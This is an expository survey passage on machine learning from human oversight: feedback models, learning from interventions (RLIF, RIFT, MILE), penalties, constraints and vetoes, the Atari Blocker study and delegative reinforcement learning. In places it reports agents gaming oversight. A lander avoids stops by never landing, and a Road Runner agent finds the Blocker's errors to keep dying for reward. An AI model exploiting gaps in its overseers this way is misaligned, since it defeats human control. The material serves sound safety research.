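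The participants said nothing about roughly 30% of the moves, so the learner also had to interpret silence. Reading it as "good" improved the scores, even when the researchers had told participants that the learner would read it as "poor". This may be partly because the recorded play was much better than random. A learner that watched mostly bad play might do better by reading silence as "poor".

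The formula is also vulnerable to repeated errors because it assumes that errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If an overseer confuses two corridors and labels the long route "wrong" three times, a robot with C = 0.8 counts that one misunderstanding as three separate pieces of evidence and gives the long route only a 1.5% chance of being right.

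### Feedback relative to current behaviour

In policy shaping, an action is either right or wrong, regardless of what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds the dog's behaviour was bad (it crossed the area), alright (it took a safe detour) or good (it took the shortest safe route), depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the safe detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, with negative scores for criticism and positive scores for praise, participants gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

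MacGlashan and colleagues therefore modelled feedback with the advantage function:

advantage of an action = expected return after taking that action − expected return under the current policy

Both returns assume that the agent follows its current policy afterwards. For the delivery robot under H1, where delivery and the vase both matter, the advantage depends on the robot's habit as follows:

| The robot's current habit | Short route | Long route | Stay put |
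|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the short route | 0 | +16 | +14 |
| Always stays put | −14 | +2 | 0 |
| Always takes the long route | −16 | 0 | −2 |

An overseer who is used to broken vases strongly praises a robot for standing still, while one who is used to deliveries mildly criticizes it. A robot that treats the praise as a permanent label may conclude that standing still is correct. Under the advantage model, the praise only means that standing still is better than breaking the vase. Once the robot habitually stands still, doing so earns no further praise, and taking the long route is worth +2.

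The model also explains why teachers praise a behaviour less as the learner masters it. If the robot takes the short and the long route equally often, its average return is −6 and the long route has an advantage of 8. If it takes the long route 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.4 and the advantage falls to 1.6. A robot that interpreted the decline in praise as a fall in reward might abandon a correct behaviour.

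MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm called COACH on this idea. It makes each action more or less probable in proportion to the score the teacher gives it. If the scores equal the advantage, these adjustments lead to a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy may be better. The teacher cannot see the agent's policy and has to estimate it from the agent's actions.

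Timing is another difficulty, because people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot in the experiments chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a score could refer to a decision 6 to 24 steps earlier. COACH assigned each score to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and spread some of the effect over the actions before it. A special score of +4 also applied to actions much further back, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence.

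COACH learned five behaviours on a wheeled robot with a camera, each in less than two minutes. The comparison algorithm, TAMER, treats each score as an example of a fixed value for an action. It learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for standing still and later a single one. Because the later total was smaller, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of standing still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive score for an action makes it more likely. One of the researchers did the training, so the robot results do not establish that an untrained person could use COACH equally well.

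The virtual dog experiment does not fit the advantage model exactly either. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but participants gave the dog with the alright record −18.3 for doing so. They seem to have compared it with the shortest route as well as with its own past. Similarly, participants in Ho and colleagues' study reduced their praise as the dog improved but still praised it after a week of perfect behaviour. A learner that uses only one of these standards will misread some of the feedback.

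### Judging an action and naming one

All these methods try to learn more from what researchers call evaluative advice, a judgment that comes after the action. An overseer can also give informative advice by saying what to do. With three behaviours available, naming the right one can carry up to 1.58 bits of information, while "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared judgments with recommendations from 20 people who had no background in machine learning. The learner controlled a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it had to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ten participants judged the car's last action and ten recommended "left" or "right" for the next one. The researchers explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. Recommendations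 were about twice as accurate as judgments, and participants gave them on more than twice as many steps. As in the kitchen experiment, about two thirds of the judgments were positive.

The difference in accuracy was very clear statistically, but the researchers suspected that part of it came from the task. The best direction for the car usually stays the same for many steps, so a late recommendation is often still correct, whereas a late judgment may be applied to a different action and become wrong. Recommendations might lose much of their advantage in a task where the best action changes at every step. The evidence for some of the other differences was weaker. Because the groups were small, Bignold and colleagues counted results as significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, more than twice the usual 0.05. By the usual standard, they did not show that people who gave recommendations used a larger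 share of their opportunities to advise.

The simulated teacher in the policy-shaping experiments labelled actions "right" or "wrong" after the agent had taken them, which is evaluative advice. Bignold and colleagues also cite these experiments as evidence that agents learn faster from informative advice, but the experiments compared ways of interpreting judgments and did not test recommendations.

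Krening and Feigh (2019) made a more direct comparison in *Newtonian Action Advice*. They had 24 people train two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned from spoken praise and criticism by policy shaping. The other followed spoken directions such as "left" or "down", kept following each one for several steps, and remembered the advice for the places it had passed. Participants spoke to the two agents about equally often, but the agent that took directions earned more reward in less training time. Participants also found it less frustrating and more intelligent.

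The second agent was also more obedient, so this does not isolate the effect of informative advice. It followed advice immediately, while the policy-shaping agent combined the feedback with its own estimates. Participants' frustration depended largely on whether they felt powerless and whether they could see how the agent used their input. If the advice is wrong, the obedient agent repeats the mistake whenever it returns to the same place, until somebody corrects it.

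### The wrong choice set

An agent can have a good model of how people judge and still be wrong about which options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, is named for this problem. The delivery robot example shows which mistakes about the choice set are harmless and which reverse the agent's conclusion.

Suppose the overseer has a remote control with two buttons, "short route" and "stay put". H1 is true, and the overseer presses "stay put". The robot should conclude that staying beats the short route, which rules out H3 (the vase is worth nothing) but leaves H1 and H2 (delivery is worth nothing). Now suppose the robot wrongly believes there is a third button, "long route". If the overseer always picks the best option, pressing "stay put" with three buttons available would mean that staying beats both routes, which is true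 only under H2. The robot therefore rejects H1 and wrongly concludes that delivering the cup is worth nothing.

The mistake can change what the robot does. A robot that starts with a probability of 80% for H1 and 10% each for H2 and H3 would deliver by the long route. With β = 1, the correct reading of "stay put" raises H1 to 89% and gives the long route an expected return of 0.9, so the robot still delivers. If the robot imagines the third button, H1 falls to 49%, H2 rises to 51%, and the long route has an expected return of −3.1. The robot then stays where it is, even though the overseer's answer was correct.

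Leaving out an option is usually less dangerous. Suppose the remote control does have all three buttons and the overseer presses "long route", but the robot thinks that only "long route" and "stay put" were available. It correctly concludes that the long route beats staying and rules out H2, but it doesn't learn that the long route also beats the short one. The best of three options is also the best of any two that include it, so a perfectly consistent overseer's choice cannot lead this robot to discard the truth. A robot that started with equal probabilities still takes the long route.

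But missing that conclusion matters if the robot was already 90% sure of H3. It raises the probability of H3 to 95%, takes the short route and breaks the vase. With the correct choice set, it would have ruled out H3 and delivered safely.

An imaginary option does no harm if nobody would want it. Suppose the robot wrongly believes the overseer has a fourth button that makes it drive in circles, which loses 30 points under every hypothesis. The robot learns almost nothing when the overseer doesn't press that button. Imaginary options do harm when the overseer would have preferred them to the option chosen, because the robot concludes that the overseer didn't want them when they were simply unavailable.

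## What an agent learns when it is only told what not to do

Suppose the delivery robot interprets every stop correctly and never repeats a behaviour that the overseer has stopped. One might expect this robot to learn its job eventually, by the following argument:

1. The overseer intervenes when the agent behaves badly.
2. The agent learns to avoid interventions.
3. Therefore, the agent learns the task.

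The conclusion doesn't follow. If the overseer steps in only to save the vase, every intervention is a response to bad behaviour, but the robot can avoid them all by standing still. The argument also needs the premise that the overseer intervenes against every behaviour that falls well short of the best one, including standing still. The agent can then learn the task by elimination, because any behaviour that draws no intervention is good.

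### Interventions as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, turned this argument into a learning algorithm. A person watches the robot and can take over for a few steps at any time. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the action just before each intervention and 0 to every other action. A standard reinforcement learning method then looks for the policy with the highest total reward. The robot receives no reward for completing the task.

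Earlier methods treated interventions as demonstrations. In DAgger, an expert names the right action in the situations the learner gets into, and the learner imitates it. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the learner goes wrong, and the learner imitates the corrections. Both work well if the expert acts well, but neither gives the learner a way to surpass the expert. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas a car that learns to avoid interventions can stay out of the situation. People also often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

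RLIF doesn't require good corrections, but it does require the timing of interventions to reflect how bad the robot's actions are. Luo and colleagues modelled the timing as follows:

P(intervention) = β if Q(expert's action) > Q(robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here, Q is the overseer's estimate of the long-run reward of an action, and δ is the shortfall the overseer tolerates. β is close to 1, such as 0.95, so the overseer usually intervenes when the shortfall exceeds δ and rarely otherwise. The estimates come from a reference policy, which can be better than the expert's own policy because people can often judge a skill they have not mastered.

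Under this model, Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V\* − V(learned) ≤ min{V\* − V(reference), V\* − V(expert)} + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

V is a policy's expected return, V\* is the best possible return, and γ is the discount factor. ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's or from the reference policy's, whichever is more often. The learned policy performs nearly as well as the overseer's skill or judgment would allow, whichever is better, and the possible shortfall grows with the overseer's tolerance. The corresponding limit for DAgger includes the expert's skill but not the overseer's judgment, so for the same ε the limit for RLIF is at least as good.

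The missing premise is that δ is small. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5 points. With δ = 2, it is 100 points, as large as the maximum return, so the limit no longer excludes any policy. The proof also assumes that the overseer applies the same tolerance everywhere. An overseer who is strict near the vase and indifferent elsewhere violates this assumption, because their tolerance is high in most of the building.

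Luo and colleagues tested the algorithm on Adroit pen, a task in which a simulated robotic hand turns a pen to a target position. They used programs of varying skill as the expert. The table gives the learner's success rate as a percentage.

| Expert's own success rate | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
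| About 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| About 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |

With well-timed interventions, RLIF did better than HG-DAgger at every level of expert skill, and an expert that succeeded 10% of the time trained a learner that succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. RLIF did worse with random interventions than imitation alone, which had a 54.1% success rate using the 50 demonstrations that every method started with.

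The learner's score depended more on how well the overseer judged when to intervene than on how good the corrections were. In a walking task where a good reference expert scores 100, an expert that scored about 20 trained a learner to score 103 if the overseer used an accurate estimate of value to decide when to intervene. With a poor estimate, the same expert's learner scored 34. An expert that scored 110 trained a learner that averaged 79 with the poor estimate, and the results varied widely.

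Luo and colleagues acknowledged that their model of timing might not fully represent people, so they also had a human operator train a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the robot fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a cloth-unfolding task, it succeeded 95% of the time. The operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be doing poorly, as the missing premise requires. But the robot started with five imperfect demonstrations and stored the operator's corrections, so these results do not show what it could have learned from stops alone.

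### The policies that interventions leave open

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out what happens when the overseer's timing is less informative. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over all steps t of γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

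This description makes the problem linear. A policy's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Its intervention rate is the same sum with the reward replaced by φ(s, a), the probability that the overseer intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent can mix its actions freely, the occupancy measures of all its policies form a convex shape with flat sides. The policies with the lowest intervention rate make up one face of this shape, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face. It can be a corner, an edge or a larger side.

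The delivery robot's behaviour can be treated as a single choice among three options. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are always taking the short route, always taking the long route and always staying put. If the overseer stops only the short route, the policies that never cause an intervention are those on the edge between the other two corners, so the robot can deliver every time, half of the time or never. If the overseer also intervenes when the robot stays put, the only such policy is always taking the long route.

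The informativeness of the overseer's interventions depends on the spread of true reward across this face:

spread = largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face

A small spread means that the interventions are highly informative, because every policy that avoids them is about equally good. Pronovost and colleagues usually simulated an overseer who intervenes when an action is more than B points worse than the best one. If H1 is true, so that both the delivery and the vase matter, the long route is worth 2 points, staying put 0 and the short route −14. The spread then depends on B as follows:

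| Threshold B | Behaviours the overseer stops | Behaviours that remain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short route, staying put | Long route | 0 |
| 5 | Short route | Long route, staying put | 2 |
| 20 | None | All three | 16 |

The spread compares only the policies that remain, so it does not show whether the overseer has ruled out the best one. If a nervous overseer stops the robot on both routes, staying put is the only policy left. The spread is then zero, but the robot earns 0 points instead of 2.

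An intervention can also rule out actions that come long before it. Suppose the robot cannot turn around in the corridor that leads past the vase. Even if the overseer stops it only at the vase, the robot has to avoid entering the corridor, because once inside, it cannot avoid an intervention. Pronovost and colleagues therefore define a smaller decision problem with only the states and actions an agent can use without ever causing an intervention. They assume that at least one policy never causes one.

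RLIF's learning method includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably that encourages exploration. As the weight of this bonus shrinks towards zero, the agent stops causing interventions, but the bonus still determines which of the remaining policies it learns. Pronovost and colleagues' main result is a proof that this policy is the same one the agent would learn in the smaller problem if the entropy bonus were its only reward. The agent therefore acts as randomly as the prohibitions allow. If only the long route and staying put remain, the delivery robot chooses each half of the time and earns 1 point on average.

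### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent has to bring a spacecraft down safely on a landing area. In one version, the overseer intervened only when the craft was descending too fast close to the ground. A good pilot never breaks this rule, but an agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, just as a language model can avoid giving harmful answers by evading questions. The agent's behaviour also varied greatly between training runs, because many ways of not landing satisfy the rule equally well.

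Their remedy is residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It starts with a prior policy, for example one that the agent has learned by imitation, and penalises the agent both for interventions and for departing from this policy. The agent maximises the discounted sum of

−φ − ω × (divergence of the new policy from the prior policy)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical, and ω sets its weight. Pronovost and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to fine-tuning the prior policy with reinforcement learning, using interventions as the penalty.

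For a single choice, the solution has a simple form:

new probability of a behaviour ∝ prior probability × exp(−φ ÷ ω)

Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy takes the short route with probability 0.6, takes the long route with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.1. Its average true reward is 0.6 × (−14) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = −7.8. The overseer always stops the short route and never intervenes otherwise. With ω = 1, the penalty for leaving the prior policy is too strong, so the robot still takes the short route 36% of the time and earns −4.0. With ω = 0.1, it takes the short route less than 0.01% of the time. As ω approaches zero, the short route disappears and the other two behaviours keep their proportions of 3 to 1:

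| Policy | Short route | Long route | Stay put | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −7.8 |
| Avoiding interventions, with an entropy bonus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| RIFT, as ω approaches zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Best policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the improvement over the prior policy comes from the prohibition, which rules out breaking the vase. The extra half point comes from the prior policy, which was more likely to deliver than to stay put. RIFT in effect replaces the zero reward for behaviours that aren't prohibited with the logarithm of their probability under the prior policy, so the more probable ones score higher.

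The prior policy can also be misleading. If it had taken the long route with probability 0.1 and stayed put with probability 0.3, RIFT would have earned 0.5 points, less than the entropy bonus alone. If H2 were true and delivery were worth nothing, an overseer with a threshold of 5 would also stop the long route. An overseer who only guards the vase would not, and the robot with the original prior policy would earn −6 on average by continuing to deliver. Pronovost and colleagues proved more generally that whenever at least two occupancy measures remain, any fixed rule for choosing between them is wrong for some reward function.

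RIFT is guaranteed never to cause more interventions than the prior policy, and to cause fewer unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible rate. An entropy bonus has no such guarantee. With a weight of 1, it would make the delivery robot take the short route 16% of the time, which is worse than a prior policy that takes it 10% of the time. RIFT's guarantee covers only the number of interventions, not success at the task. A separate bound limits the loss of true reward, but it loosens as the prior policy's preferences diverge from the true reward.

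In the lander experiment, agents trained with RIFT learned to land. When the overseer's rule concerned only the craft's horizontal movement, some crashed, which the rule did not prohibit. Pronovost and colleagues also tried rules so strict that they prohibited part of the expert's own behaviour. The agents then approached the landing area more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt. So an agent can still complete its task under an overcautious prohibition if another way of doing it remains.

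RLIF did well when the simulated overseer stopped even slightly inferior actions, but its performance fell as the overseer became more tolerant. RIFT improved on the prior policy across most of this range. The difference between the two methods was largest when the interventions were uninformative and the prior policy was good. In Half Cheetah, a running task, the RLIF agent bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

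Pronovost and colleagues then made the interventions late or unreliable and measured how often the trained agent succeeded:

| Interventions | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in about 99% of full-length episodes | 59% | 61% |

Late stops penalise the wrong actions, but RIFT can compensate by relying on its prior policy. Frequent false alarms are harder to overcome because they cut most episodes short, so the agent rarely sees what comes later.

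The way the software records a stop also matters. If the learning algorithm assumes that no rewards follow a stop, the agent loses everything it could have earned later. In one test, this was enough to make the agent put avoiding interventions ahead of the task, even though the interventions carried no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues therefore had the algorithm estimate future rewards as if the episode had continued.

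They also built a prior policy that should not help. They trained it only to avoid interventions, so it contained no information about the task beyond what the interventions had already provided. It succeeded almost 50% of the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully change that rate. For the delivery robot, the equivalent is a prior policy that already avoids the short route and chooses the other two behaviours equally often. Further stops on the short route cannot improve it. A prior policy's usefulness here depends on whether it prefers the better of the behaviours that the overseer allows, and its success rate is a poor guide to that.

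The experts in these experiments were all programs with access to an optimal policy, not people. The useful prior policies were trained to imitate demonstrations by the same optimal policy, so RIFT's ability to land came at least partly from those demonstrations.

### What silence can teach

An overseer who watches without intervening also provides information. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that a person who could have taken over but didn't must have found the robot's behaviour good enough. To use this information, the robot needs a model of when the person would intervene.

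In their model, the overseer decides before seeing the robot's next action and so relies on an expectation of what the robot will do. The probability of an intervention is

P(intervention) = Φ(value of the overseer's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the formula with a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would have worse consequences.

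Suppose the overseer expects the delivery robot to stay put. If H1 is true, the overseer would take the long route, which is worth 2 points more than staying put. With c = 1, the overseer intervenes with probability Φ(2 − 0 − 1) = 84% and is silent with probability 16%. If H2 is true, staying put is already the best choice, so the overseer is silent with probability 84%. Silence is therefore about five times as likely under H2 as under H1, so the robot can take it as evidence that nobody wants the cup.

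With c = 4, the overseer is silent with probability 98% under H1 and almost 100% under H2, so silence carries almost no information about delivery. If the robot assumes c = 1 when the true value is 4, it treats the overseer's reluctance to get up as approval of standing still. It makes the same mistake if the overseer intends only to protect the vase. The robot can therefore learn from silence if it has an accurate model of when the overseer intervenes, but an inaccurate model can lead it to the wrong conclusion.

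MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the overseer's preferred policy and one for what the overseer expects the robot to do. The networks learn to predict when the overseer intervenes and what corrections the overseer makes. The method does not need a reward function, because in the Boltzmann model the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. However, MILE uses the corrections as demonstrations, so it learns from more than prohibitions.

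In four simulated tasks with 15 episodes of training, MILE did at least as well as RLIF and several imitation methods, but the simulated overseers chose when to intervene according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. The robot experiment is better evidence that MILE is useful. A real robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, and its starting policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do this. After four rounds of three attempts each, with a person intervening, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods barely improved. In a further study with 10 participants, MILE's model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

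### When people step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, although a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found evidence that people react to more than the current moment. Over 24 training runs, eight participants supervised simulated robots learning three manipulation tasks. The researchers judged the robots' actions using value estimates from policies they had trained separately on each task.

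If people intervened as RLIF assumes, the robot's actions should have been noticeably worse just before they took over. But compared with the best available action, they were about equally good whether or not the participant intervened. The difference was in the robot's recent progress:

progress = value of the current state − value of the state k steps earlier

Participants tended to take over after this had levelled off or turned negative. Their corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations and did not consistently improve the robot's position.

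Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated overseer who is more likely to intervene when progress falls below a threshold. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this overseer as in tests with people, but not with an overseer who reacted to single bad actions. In the tests with people, four participants intervened in two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the number of steps allowed. Poorly timed interventions may not be the only reason, because a method that used a reward for completing the task as well as the interventions also failed. The samples were small, and the researchers call for a larger and more varied group of participants.

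If the delivery robot stands still and makes no progress, an overseer like these participants would eventually take over, which would show that standing still is not good enough. But if the overseer waits ten steps, RLIF penalises only the last one and gives the other nine the same reward as successful work. *GAINS* (2026) describes human intervention signals as often delayed and inconsistent, and *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a decreasing penalty over several of the steps before an intervention. Both methods also reward the robot for completing the task.

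The participants were helping to train a robot, so they had a reason to step in when it stopped making progress. Someone whose only job is to protect a vase has no such reason and may let the robot stand still all day. Standing still would then earn the best possible score under RLIF, which penalizes the robot only when someone intervenes.

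## Prohibitions combined with a separate source of task information

An overseer who only protects the vase cannot teach the robot to deliver, but the robot may be able to learn this from another source. RIFT used a prior policy. The robot could also learn from a reward that it observes directly. Suppose a sensor on the table gives the robot 10 points when the cup arrives and a meter deducts 1 point per step, but the reward does not account for the vase.

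| What the robot has | Short route | Long route | Stay put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward only | 6 | 2 | 0 | Short route, for a true return of −14 |
| Prohibition only | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Long route or staying put, with no reason to prefer either |
| Both | Forbidden | 2 | 0 | Long route, for a true return of 2 |

The sensor shows that delivery has value, which rules out H2, and the prohibition shows that the vase has value, which rules out H3, leaving only H1. This inference works because the robot knows that the sensor does not measure the vase. If the robot assumed the observed reward was the complete reward, it would have to treat the prohibition as a mistake.

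Even together, the two signals can miss something the overseer cares about. If the long route leaves muddy tracks on a carpet, and the tracks lower the route's true return by 5 points to −3, the robot would still take it because neither signal covers the tracks.

### Penalty, constraint and veto

A designer can build the prohibition into the robot in three ways. One is a penalty, which subtracts points after the robot does the forbidden thing. The short route looks 4 points better than the long one, so the penalty must exceed 4 points if the overseer catches every violation, 8 if the overseer catches half, and 40 if the overseer catches one in ten.

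If the overseer raises false alarms, a very large penalty makes the robot stay put. Suppose the overseer catches half of the trips along the short route and wrongly penalises 10% of the trips along the long one. The penalty then has to lie between 10 and 20 points, because above 20 the robot doesn't move. If the overseer wrongly penalises 20% of the long trips, no size of penalty works, because the robot breaks the vase below 12 points and stands still above 12.

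A robot penalized for breaking the vase will still break it if the short route earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. A five-point penalty is enough to prevent this in this building, but in one where the long route takes 10 steps, that route earns 0 and the short route earns 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot breaks the vase.

A constraint limits how often the robot may do the forbidden thing, so no penalty has to be set. The robot maximises its reward within that limit. Some developers of language models similarly train one model for reward and another for cost. If the limit is zero, the robot leaves the vase intact in both buildings and delivers by the long route in the first. If the limit is 10% of trips, the robot takes the short route on one trip in ten, because this raises its observed return from 2 to 2.4, but its true return falls to 0.4. The robot also has to know what the constraint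 forbids. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that some earlier work assumes the agent knows from the start which actions are catastrophic, and other work assumes it starts with a fully safe policy.

A veto stops the action before the robot carries it out, so it can save even the first vase. What the robot learns from a veto depends on what happens next. If the overseer makes the robot stand still, an attempt at the short route earns 0 and the robot learns to prefer the long route. If the overseer steers the robot on to the long route instead, an attempt at the short route earns the same 2 points as choosing the long route, so the robot has no reason to stop trying the short route and the overseer can never leave. A penalty for each blocked attempt solves this.

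### Blocking mistakes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, combined a veto with a penalty and compared the result with a penalty alone. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the veto permanently. They set the Blocker to err on the side of blocking too much.

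The game score supplied the task information throughout. The overseer only had to see a catastrophe coming and avert it, which required no skill at the game. The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A last-moment veto would not help a robot that cannot turn around in the corridor.

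Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the veto, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The penalty alone reduced catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return the agent could achieve, so an ideal learner would have stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it continues to train. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer experiences the penalty, and new training gradually overwrites what it learned there. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and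 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action choice. The 4-point threshold for the delivery robot therefore applies only if the robot remembers its penalties, while a veto protects the vase even if the robot forgets them.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The Blocker for Road Runner was less reliable. An agent in that game can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent's search for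 reward had in effect led it to the Blocker's errors. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

Labour was the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as follows:

overseer's time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Collection takes longer as the agent becomes safer, because the overseer has to watch longer for each example. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many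 rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments in its current form. They suggested, among other things, calling the overseer only when the agent approaches unfamiliar situations. Robotics researchers have continued to automate the overseer's role. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned intervention agent that decides when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control, while a person can still step in for safety.

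### Traps and delegation

To ask for help only when necessary, an agent has to recognise a dangerous action before trying it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives conditions under which this is possible even in environments with traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. For example, an agent might earn 1 point per step as long as it chooses action a, but if it ever chooses b, it moves to another state and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b have swapped roles.

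An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to guess, and in at least one environment its first guess will be wrong at least half the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999, a correct first guess is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 10,000 points. The agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, is therefore at least about 5,000 points in that environment. Extending the horizon does not help because the regret grows in proportion to it.

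Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent is reset at regular intervals. Kosoy instead gave the agent the extra action of delegating a step to an advisor. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what state followed. It also observes its reward, so it does not depend on the advisor for information about the goal.

The advisor has to be "sane", which means two things in every state:

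- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give all the hypotheses equal probability.
2. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopt the policy that would be optimal if it were true.
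3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If the advisor would never take it under even one of them, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule from the new state and, after a delegation, from the advisor's action.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the one in use, choose only actions that are safe under all the others, or delegate, until the interval ends.

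In the example with two environments, suppose the agent samples the hypothesis that action *a* is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never choose *a*, so the agent delegates to the advisor, who chooses *a*. This eliminates the other hypothesis, and the agent needs no more help.

Delegation becomes rare because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about the advisor, and the advisor's action then helps to show which is correct. Each delegation yields information on the order of η × ε. The agent's initial uncertainty about N hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is on the order of ln N ÷ (ηε). Without the threshold η, a hypothesis with a tiny probability could force the agent to delegate, but the threshold also creates a small risk that the agent will discard the true hypothesis.

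Kosoy proved that, with suitable choices of T and η, the regret grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, these expressions equal 10% of the possible return (1,000 points out of 10,000) and 10 delegations. At γ = 0.99999999, they equal 1% of the possible return and 100 delegations.

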